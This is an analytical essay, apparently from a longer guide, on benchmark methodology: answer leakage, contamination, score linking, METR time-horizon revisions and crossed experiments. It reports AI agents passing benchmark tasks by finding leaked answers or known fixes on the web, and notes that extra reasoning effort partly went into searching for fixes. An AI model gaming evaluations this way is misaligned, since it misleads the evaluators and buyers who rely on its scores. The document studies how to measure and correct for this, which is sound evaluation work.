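The agent's accuracy rose sharply as soon as it found a page containing the answer. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before finding such a page and 79% just after. Part of that rise is artificial, because the study counted a turn without a provisional answer as wrong. Pages that contained only the question didn't reliably help, and on two benchmarks the agent did worse on questions where its searches had led to benchmark-related sites. Counting visits to such sites is therefore a poor way to measure score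 inflation.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The 4% appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches turned up no benchmark-related sites (20.8%). Those 77 questions may simply have been harder. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers could have added at most two percentage points.

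Commercial agents also find leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leakage can have added very little to its score. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

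The study recommends giving all agents the same closed collection of documents. This makes comparisons fairer and lets the evaluator remove copies of the benchmark. But it tests a narrower skill than searching the open web, where an agent also has to deal with missing pages and unreliable sites. For a product that searches the web, it may be better to use new questions whose answers nobody has published in one place.

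### Estimating the inflation and reporting a second score

An evaluator can combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide what help is legitimate before running the test. For a coding agent, this might include general documentation and published packages, but not the fix for the task or a later version of the same project.
2. Build a sealed environment that blocks the known leaks, and check that the reference solutions still pass in it.
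3. Run every model several times in both environments, with the same tasks, harness, prompt and limits.
4. Have a model review the open attempts without seeing whether they passed. People should check a sample of the attempts it flagged and of those it didn't. Review some sealed attempts too, since agents may find a route that nobody thought to block.
5. Compare the two environments task by task.
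6. Test the model on new tasks to look for contamination, which sealing can't remove.

Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks, and the review finds that 120 of its successes with open access used the known fix. (All figures in this example are invented.)

| Way of scoring | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 400 | 80% |
| Open access, retrieved answers counted as failures | 280 | 56% |
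| Sealed environment | 350 | 70% |

The 56% is too low an estimate of ability, because the model might have solved many of the 120 tasks by itself. In the sealed environment, it solves 78 of them and fails the other 42, which lowers its score by 8.4 points. Among the remaining 380 tasks, it fails 12 that it had solved before and solves four that it had failed, a net loss of 1.6 points. Together, these losses account for the 10-point difference between the open and sealed scores.

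The evaluator should read the 12 attempts that failed without any sign of earlier copying. If most of them failed because the agent couldn't reach ordinary documentation, the sealed environment is too strict. If the agent simply made different mistakes, chance is the more likely cause. Comparing two open runs shows how many tasks change from success to failure when access stays the same.

Suppose the model scores 70% on the 500 public tasks in the sealed environment and 64% on 300 new ones. An older model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% and 47%. Subtracting its 3-point drop from the new model's 6-point drop leaves an estimate of 3 points for contamination. But with one attempt per task, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is compatible with both no contamination and a serious problem. The evaluator should report the estimate with its margin of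 error, or write more new tasks, rather than subtract 3 points and publish 67% as the corrected score.

The published result should give the open and sealed scores side by side for every model, and state which sources were blocked, how many successes used a known answer, and how accurate the review was. It should not call either score the "true score". The sealed score measures performance without the blocked sources, but may still include memorised answers. The report should list the score on new tasks separately, because those tasks may be harder or easier than the public ones.

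## Comparing scores when the test gets harder or easier

New tasks protect a benchmark from contamination, but they are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. Maintainers also change the difficulty when they remove faulty tasks, or when they write a harder version because the leading models solve nearly every task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how each harder benchmark starts a new series of scores that can't be joined to the old one. A model that scores 70% on this year's version may be better or worse than one that scored 75% on last year's.

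The best-known case is ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably slightly harder. Anyone who compared a new model's score on this test with an old model's published score might have concluded that models had got worse. But the models stayed in largely the same order, and the better ones tended to lose less accuracy.

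A stable ranking helps only if every model has taken the new test. If the old and new models took different versions, the evaluator needs a scale that separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Examiners have long used item response theory for this purpose in tests of people. A common version of its formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

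P(correct) is the probability that a model solves a given task, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. When θ and b are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Near the 50% mark, an extra 0.2 of ability raises the chance by about 5 percentage points if a is 1 and about 10 if a is 2.

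In this invented example, a is 1 for every task and all the tasks in a test are equally hard.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Score on the easier test (b = 0) | Score on the harder test (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| New | 1.2 | 76.9% | 66.8% |

The new model scores higher than the old one on both tests. But if the old model took only the easier test and the new model only the harder one, the published scores would be 73.1% and 66.8%, and the new model would look about six points worse.

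No fixed number of points corrects for this, because the size of the drop depends on the model's ability. The old model scores 10.9 points lower on the harder test, and the new one scores 10.1 points lower. A much stronger model, with an ability of 4, would lose only about one point, from 98.2% to 97.1%. The ImageNet results show roughly the same pattern, with better models losing less.

### Linking through shared tasks or shared models

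Linking means placing scores from different versions of a test on one scale. The versions must share either some tasks or some of the models tested.

Suppose the maintainers keep some of the old tasks in the new version. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so the evaluator sets the old tasks' difficulty at 0. The old model's 73.1% then corresponds to an ability of 1.0. The new model solves 76.9% of the shared tasks, which gives it an ability of 1.2. It solves 66.8% of the new tasks, which is the score a model with an ability of 1.2 gets when the difficulty is 0.5. The new model's ability is therefore 0.2 higher than the old model's, and the new tasks are 0.5 harder than the old ones.

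With shared models, the evaluator instead runs the old model on the new tasks. It scores 62.2%, and since its ability is 1.0, the new tasks must have a difficulty of 0.5. The new model scores 66.8% on the same tasks, so its ability is 1.2. The two test versions don't need to share any tasks, but the old model must still be available and run under the same conditions as before.

Real tasks vary in difficulty and discrimination, so statistical software estimates all the values together. Chance also matters more than the example suggests. If the new model attempts 100 shared tasks once each, its estimated ability has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.46, more than twice the gap between the two models. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 would take about 540 tasks. For a release decision, running both models on the new version and comparing them directly is usually simpler. Linking is useful when that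 is impossible or when someone wants a trend across many years of models.

Contamination can badly distort the link between two tests. Suppose the new model was trained on the shared tasks and solves 85% of them instead of 76.9%. Its estimated ability rises from 1.2 to 1.73. It still solves 66.8% of the new tasks, so the evaluator concludes that they have a difficulty of 1.03, about twice the true value. This error inflates the estimated ability of every other model scored on the new tasks. An uncontaminated third model with a true ability of 1.0 solves 62.2% of them, and the evaluator estimates its ability at 1.53.

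Shared models can cause the same problem. If the old model's 73.1% was partly due to memorised answers and its true ability is only 0.8, it will score 57.4% on the new tasks. The evaluator will then estimate the tasks' difficulty as 0.7 instead of 0.5 and overrate every later model by 0.2.

An evaluator can sometimes tell that a model has already seen some of the shared tasks by checking its results on each one. The tasks it has seen will be unusually easy for it compared with the others, and the evaluator can repeat the calculation without them. If the model has seen all of the shared tasks, none may stand out. A model is less likely to have seen shared tasks that the maintainers have never published.

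### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses shared models to link dozens of benchmarks into one score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single task:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The team fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare GPT-2 and GPT-5 even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of other models connects the tests they did take. To keep these connections strong, the team left out models with results on three benchmarks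 or fewer.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the team gave WinoGrande, an old and now easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The published index uses numbers that are easier to read. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that relies on the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them.

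The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The single number is therefore a useful summary, but it can mislead a buyer with a specialised need.

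Test conditions also affect the index. Many of its scores come from outside Epoch AI, where different models were often tested in different harnesses. For each model and benchmark, the index takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and provider. That is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it probably favours models tested in more ways, since each extra run is another chance of a lucky result. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the data how much more ability a good score would require, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty.

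Epoch AI has itself published evidence of the index's limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Another objection, from Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is to converting the index into hours of human work. Among the models METR has measured, the time horizon at 80% success doubled with about every five index points, and forecasters have used this rule to estimate horizons for newer models. Naam compared such estimates with data on AI's performance on real tasks at two companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes (after Naam's adjustments), and 41 times too long for Google, where the 80% horizon was nine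 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from how METR defines task length. It times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's comparison gives good reason not to read a converted score as a forecast of how long an agent can work on a company's own projects, though it doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly.

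Claims about speed require stronger assumptions about the scale than rankings do. METR used Anthropic's version of the index in its November 2026 assessment of the company. It found that the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This amounts to a doubling of progress only if ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down, which depends on the shape of the curve the statisticians chose. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

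### A scale based on human time

METR's time horizon takes difficulty from people instead of from other models' results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, then fits a curve for each AI model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the item response formula again. The difficulty is the logarithm of t, the time a person needs, and the ability is the logarithm of h, the time horizon. The slope is now β instead of a. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a four-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task.

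METR measures a task's difficulty by how many minutes it takes people, which in principle lets it add or remove tasks freely. The estimated horizon still depends on which tasks of each length are in the set, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

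### METR's January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also corrected the description, the human completion time or both for another 53. Most of the removed or corrected tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

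METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing platform, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a different harness.

| Model | Horizon before (minutes) | Horizon after (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
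| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, which were very wide. For Opus 4.5, the upper bound had been 4.4 times the estimate, and adding more long tasks reduced that to 2.3 times.

The tasks and the platform changed at the same time, so METR ran extra tests to separate their effects. It tested five models on the old tasks using both platforms, and three of those models on the new set, again using both platforms. The new set includes most of the old tasks.

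| Model | Old set, Vivaria | Old set, Inspect | New set, Vivaria | New set, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

METR concluded that the platform accounted for a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the tasks and from chance. The results for o3 fit this well, because its horizon on the new tasks was almost the same on both platforms and clearly longer than on the old tasks on either one. GPT-4o fits less well, since changing only the platform lowered its horizon by about as much as changing only the tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better on Vivaria than on the other platform, probably because Vivaria's harness suited them slightly better. The platform can't explain the drop for the March 2023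 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria, shortly before the model was withdrawn.

The revision changed the trend more than it changed the estimates for most individual models. The horizon of the best models since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Over a year, those rates mean growth by a factor of 4.6 and 6.9, respectively. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The two trends also use slightly different groups of models.

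The new doubling time lies inside the old margin of error, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the margin describes how much the result might change with a completely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new set is better overall. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so the mix could change.

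Readers can get a misleading comparison by mixing figures from the two versions. On the old set, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 (138 minutes against 8.5). On the new set, it was 59 times as long. Combining GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one gives 25 times, which neither set supports.

### Changes to the analysis alone

In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates again, this time without running any new tests. The curve-fitting software had penalised steep slopes (a technique called regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model fails so few tasks that the data give little information about where its curve crosses 50%, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

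The estimates are more sensitive to such choices for stronger models. METR showed this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task. When it does, the fitted curve flattens, which moves the 50% point out to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves gave horizons up to 35% shorter for recent models.

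METR also tried leaving out the 34 public tasks, as an evaluator might if a model could have seen them. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate, and that seems a better explanation than contamination. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is also good at elsewhere.

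The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because errors that affect all the models alike cancel out of the trend. The analysis did not test changes to the set of tasks, which had shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in January.

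Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was, then compared this with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with length. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Both versions of GPT-4 fall in this range, so it is hard to say what the drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 means for the tasks they can do.

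Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its units are doubtful, which would make it more like the Epoch index than it appears.

### Harder tasks in November 2026

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The interval for the model's limit ran from five to 66 hours. In May, METR began to warn that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

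On November 20, METR published results on a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That would suggest progress has sped up compared with the January figure of 131 days, which covers models since 2023, but slowed down compared with the 89 days that the same January data gave for models since 2024. The tasks have also changed, so a fair comparison would need the same models over the same dates on both sets.

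The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are estimates. In METR's earlier data, a fifth of such estimates were wrong by a factor of more than four. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change beyond the range they studied, where there could be another flat stretch or a steep one.

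METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement and can't be checked automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff rate them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs had still improved, with Claude Opus 5.5's reaching "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to convert the ratings into hours or estimate a doubling time yet, but the ratings can be used to rank models.

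## Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the conditions

METR could separate the effect of its new platform from that of its new tasks because it had run some of the same models on both platforms and both sets of tasks. Product teams often face a similar problem when they change a model and its sandbox in the same month and can't tell which change moved the score. To find out, they can run a crossed experiment, which tests the old and new models under both the old and new conditions and gives four scores.

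| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | b |
| New model | c | d |

Comparing two scores in the same row or column changes only one thing at a time.

- The model effect is c − a under the old conditions and d − b under the new ones.
- The conditions effect is b − a for the old model and d − c for the new one.
- The interaction is (d − b) − (c − a), which is how much the new model's lead changes when the conditions change.

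A team that has only its old score, a, and its latest score, d, sees the sum of three things:

d − a = (c − a) + (b − a) + interaction

The team can't work out three unknowns from one number. It needs only b and d to predict which model will do better under the new conditions. But it needs all four scores to explain why a result changed, or to judge whether a gain measured under one set of conditions will hold under another.

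### Two Claude models in two environments

Cursor ran a crossed experiment as part of its tests of runtime leakage, using SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 coding tasks in several programming languages. Jain gives scores for 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each tested in both Cursor's standard environment and the strict one, which blocks the usual routes to the known fixes. These are the results for two versions of Claude Opus at maximum effort.

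| | Standard environment | Strict environment | Conditions effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.3 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.1 points |
| Model effect | 14.8 points | 6.0 points | |

The interaction is 5.97 − 14.83, or about −8.9 points, so more than half of the newer model's lead disappears in the strict environment. Statistical software often reports the average of the two model effects, here 10.4 points, but that figure describes neither environment. For a buyer whose programmers work on bugs nobody has fixed yet, the 6.0-point lead in the strict environment is the better guide.

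If Cursor had tested both models only in the standard environment, subtracting the same number of points from both scores to correct for leakage would have left the lead at 14.8 points. Correcting each score separately would have required knowing how much each model depended on the leaks, which the strict runs measured. The other models' results would not have helped much. Across the other 17 combinations in the table, the drop averaged 3.7 points and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. Subtracting the average drop from Opus 4.8's standard score would have given 87.5%, more than five points above its actual strict score, and subtracting the largest drop would have given 83.0%, still about a point too high.

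Cursor reports no margins of error. If each score came from one attempt per task, Wang's approximation for the noise between runs would give the interaction a standard error of about 3.1 points on these 300 tasks. The interaction would then lie between −3 and −15 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The interaction also depends on reasoning effort. At high effort instead of maximum, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.0 points in the standard environment and 4.0 in the strict one, an interaction of only −2.9. Moving Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort adds 8.1 points in the standard environment and 2.8 in the strict one. Much of the gain from extra effort in the standard environment therefore seems to have come from more successful searching for fixes. A team that measured the interaction at one effort level and applied it to another would be wrong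 by about six points.

Interactions can also change how the models rank. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 is ninth of the 18 in the standard environment, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting (79.15% against 79.00%). In the strict environment, Composer 2.5 comes last, 3.6 points behind GPT-5.4.

### Shrinking gaps near 100%

A model's lead can shrink only because the other model's score is already close to the maximum. Faisal's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and ARC Prize's for GPT-6 Astra cover both models under the same two conditions on ARC-AGI-3. The newer model leads by 7.6 points in the Standard harness (70.3% against 62.7%) and by 0.1 in the Provider Adapter (100% against 99.9%). The interaction, which is the change in the lead, is −7.5 points, but the older model's adapter score left only 0.1 points to gain. The adapter results can't show whether the improvement would matter to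 a user with harder problems.

On pass-or-fail tasks, odds can help check whether crowding near the maximum score explains a change in a model's lead, because odds have no upper limit. A model that solves 91.16% of its tasks has about 10.3 successes for each failure. In Cursor's standard environment, Opus 4.8's odds of success are 3.2 times those of Opus 4.6. In the strict environment they are only 1.4 times as high, so crowding near the maximum doesn't fully explain the smaller lead. This check doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score.

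### What a missing cell costs

At GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI published a comparison of Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores differ in both the model and the test conditions.

| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 92.1-point gap can be split between the model and the harness in two ways, depending on which changes first. If the model changes first, it contributes 54.9 points, the difference between the two models in the Standard harness, and the harness contributes 37.2, the difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses. If the harness changes first, it contributes x − 7.8 points and the model contributes 99.9 − x, where x is the other model's score in the non-Standard harness. The interaction is 45.0 − x, so the two splits agree only if x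 is 45.0%.

Neither ARC Prize's announcement of the Astra results nor OpenAI's article on its two settings gives a score for Sol in the adapter on these games. The closest published result is the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games using its own version of the harness. There are at least three ways to use this result.

| Assumption about Sol | Estimated x | Interaction |
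|---|---|---|
| It gains the same 25 points on the semi-private games | 32.8% | 12.2 points |
| Its score rises by the same factor of 2.9 | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| It scores the same as on the public games | 38.3% | 6.7 points |

All three estimates suggest that Astra gained more from the adapter than Sol would have, but they vary widely and rest on guesses. Without those guesses, the evaluator can only give bounds. If the adapter doesn't lower Sol's score and Sol doesn't beat Astra, Sol's score with the adapter (x) is between 7.8% and 99.9%, and Astra's lead is between 0 and 92 points. Running Sol with the adapter would remove most of this uncertainty.

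The filled cells don't all use the same effort level either. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. With maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and the harness effect falls from 37.2 points to 35.9. The mismatch makes little difference here, but in the Standard harness, going from high to maximum effort adds 7.9 points.

### Running the experiment

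The four sets of runs should use the same tasks, number of attempts, and spread of hours and days. For each task, the evaluator averages the attempts in each cell and computes d − b − c + a. The average of this figure across tasks is the interaction, and its standard error is calculated from the variance of the per-task figures, as in a paired comparison.

An interaction is harder to measure than a model effect because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard error of s from prediction noise, the standard error is about 1.4s for the model effect under one set of conditions and 2s for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the model effect therefore takes twice as many runs per cell.

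For the invented models A and B, with their 500 tasks, s is 1.3 points for one run. To be distinguishable from chance on those tasks, an interaction must exceed about 5 points with one run per cell, or 1.6 points with ten. A team that runs every cell once and finds "no significant interaction" has therefore ruled out only large interactions.

### Estimating many effects together

Real tests have more than one condition to vary, and their results come in groups, with several attempts at each task and sometimes several tasks from one software project. Mixed-effects models are the standard way to analyse such data. They combine fixed effects, which are differences the evaluator wants to estimate individually, with random effects, which describe how much the members of a larger group vary. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an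 example from weapons testing, where a system performs a little better or worse each day. A random effect for the day accounts for that variation and lets the testers generalise beyond the few days they observed.

For a crossed benchmark test with pass-or-fail tasks, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂C + β₃MC + u

Here p is the chance of success on a task. M is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and C is 0 for the old conditions and 1 for the new ones. The product MC is 1 only when both are new, so β₃ is the interaction, measured in log-odds. The random effect u varies by task and captures differences in difficulty.

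Fitting the equation without u to the four Opus averages gives β₀ = 1.17, β₁ = 1.16, β₂ = −0.01 and β₃ = −0.80. Adding all four gives 1.52, which converts to 82%, Opus 4.8's average in the strict environment. The strict environment barely lowers the old model's score (β₂) but removes about two thirds of the new model's advantage in log-odds (β₃ against β₁). A proper fit would use the result of every attempt and give a margin of error for each coefficient.

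The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical models that group attempts by task, tasks by subject area and subject areas by broader domain. Evaluators can add terms for test conditions, such as which harness the agent used. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from stated assumptions about plausible values and produces a probability distribution for each effect.

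The main advantage of a hierarchical model is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has little data. In an invented example, a new model's lead averages 4 points over several harnesses, and the true leads vary between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3 points. In a very small test on one harness, the model leads by 14 points, with a standard error of 6. That result gets a weight of 3² / (3² + 6²), or 0.2, and the average gets the remaining 0.8, so the pooled estimate is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

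Pooling works well if the harnesses are broadly alike. If one is broken, or brings out a dangerous ability that the others don't, pooling will pull its result towards the others, so a safety team should also look at the unpooled results. Pooling also needs enough harnesses to estimate how much scores vary between them. With only two, it is better to treat them as fixed effects and draw no conclusions about other harnesses.

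### Where the variation comes from

Variance components measure how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. For example, Opus 4.7 can be added to Cursor's two models. At maximum effort, it scored 84.80% in the standard environment and 80.47% in the strict one. Differences between the model versions account for about 68% of the variation among the six scores, differences between the environments for 19%, and the interaction between model and environment, which here also includes chance, for 12%. These shares apply only to this set of models. Adding a much weaker model would raise the models' share even if the environments stayed the same.

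*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, recommends mixed-effects models and applies them to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. Two AI models can differ significantly on the questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider population of similar questions. For accuracy on that wider population, the mixed-effects model gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but it required additional assumptions about the data.

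NIST's *New Report* compares two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore gain relatively more from repeating questions on the logic task and from adding new questions on the table task, which the averages alone don't show. In the same analysis, the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

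NIST's examples separate the effect of the model from the effect of the questions. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several test conditions for diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over a number of steps instead of writing it one token after another. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the scores of one such model, LLaDA, had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across different numbers of steps, 4.3 across values of a setting called the guidance scale, 2.2 across types of GPU and 0.6 across numerical precisions.

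That order depends on how extreme the chosen settings were, and it probably won't carry over to ordinary language models, which have no such steps. Fang and colleagues also changed only one condition at a time, so their results can't show whether, say, the type of GPU matters more at low precision.

### Testing several conditions with fewer runs

A full crossed experiment tests every combination of model and conditions. If the model and three conditions can each be old or new, there are 16 combinations. With five conditions, there are 64. When agent runs are expensive, a fractional design tests a balanced selection of these combinations. For example, a design suited to comparing two models tests both under four of the eight possible combinations of three conditions. The results here are invented.

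| Harness | Sandbox | Provider | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 2 points |
| New | Old | New | 7 points |
| Old | New | New | 3 points |
| New | New | Old | 6 points |

Each condition is new in two rows and old in two, and within each pair the other two conditions are each new once and old once. The new model's lead averages 6.5 points with the new harness and 2.5 with the old one, so the interaction between model and harness is 4 points. The same calculation gives zero for the sandbox and 1 point for the provider. The team has learned that the new model's lead depends mostly on the harness, using eight cells instead of 16.

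Changing one condition at a time from the old setup would also take eight cells, but each estimate would use two of the four leads instead of all four, which would double its variance.

This saving depends on the assumption that the conditions do not affect each other. If the new model's lead depended on a particular pairing of sandbox and provider, the effect would appear to come from the harness, because the new harness is used in exactly the rows where only one of the other two conditions is new. A team that gets a surprising result should run the remaining four combinations before acting on it. Fractional designs are therefore most useful for identifying which conditions need a full crossed test. They are a poor choice if the team already suspects that two conditions affect each other, as a memory limit and the number of parallel tasks easily might.

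### When the old model or environment is gone

Providers retire models, so a team that switched models last year may be unable to test the old one under the new conditions. Stored transcripts can narrow the range of scores it might have received. In an invented example, a retired model solved 70% of its tasks with open internet access, and its transcripts show that it solved 8% of all tasks by copying the known fix. If we ignore chance and the loss of legitimate help, it would have lost at most those 8 points without internet access, so its score would have been between 62% and 70%. If the new model scores 74% without internet access, its lead under those conditions is between 4 and 12 points.

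Transcripts are more informative about stricter limits than about looser ones. If every successful attempt finished within 20 minutes, a new limit of 30 minutes would probably not have lowered the old model's score. But the transcripts don't show what the attempts that ran out of time would have achieved with another hour. They are also little use when the harness changes, because from the first step the old model would have seen different text and taken different actions.

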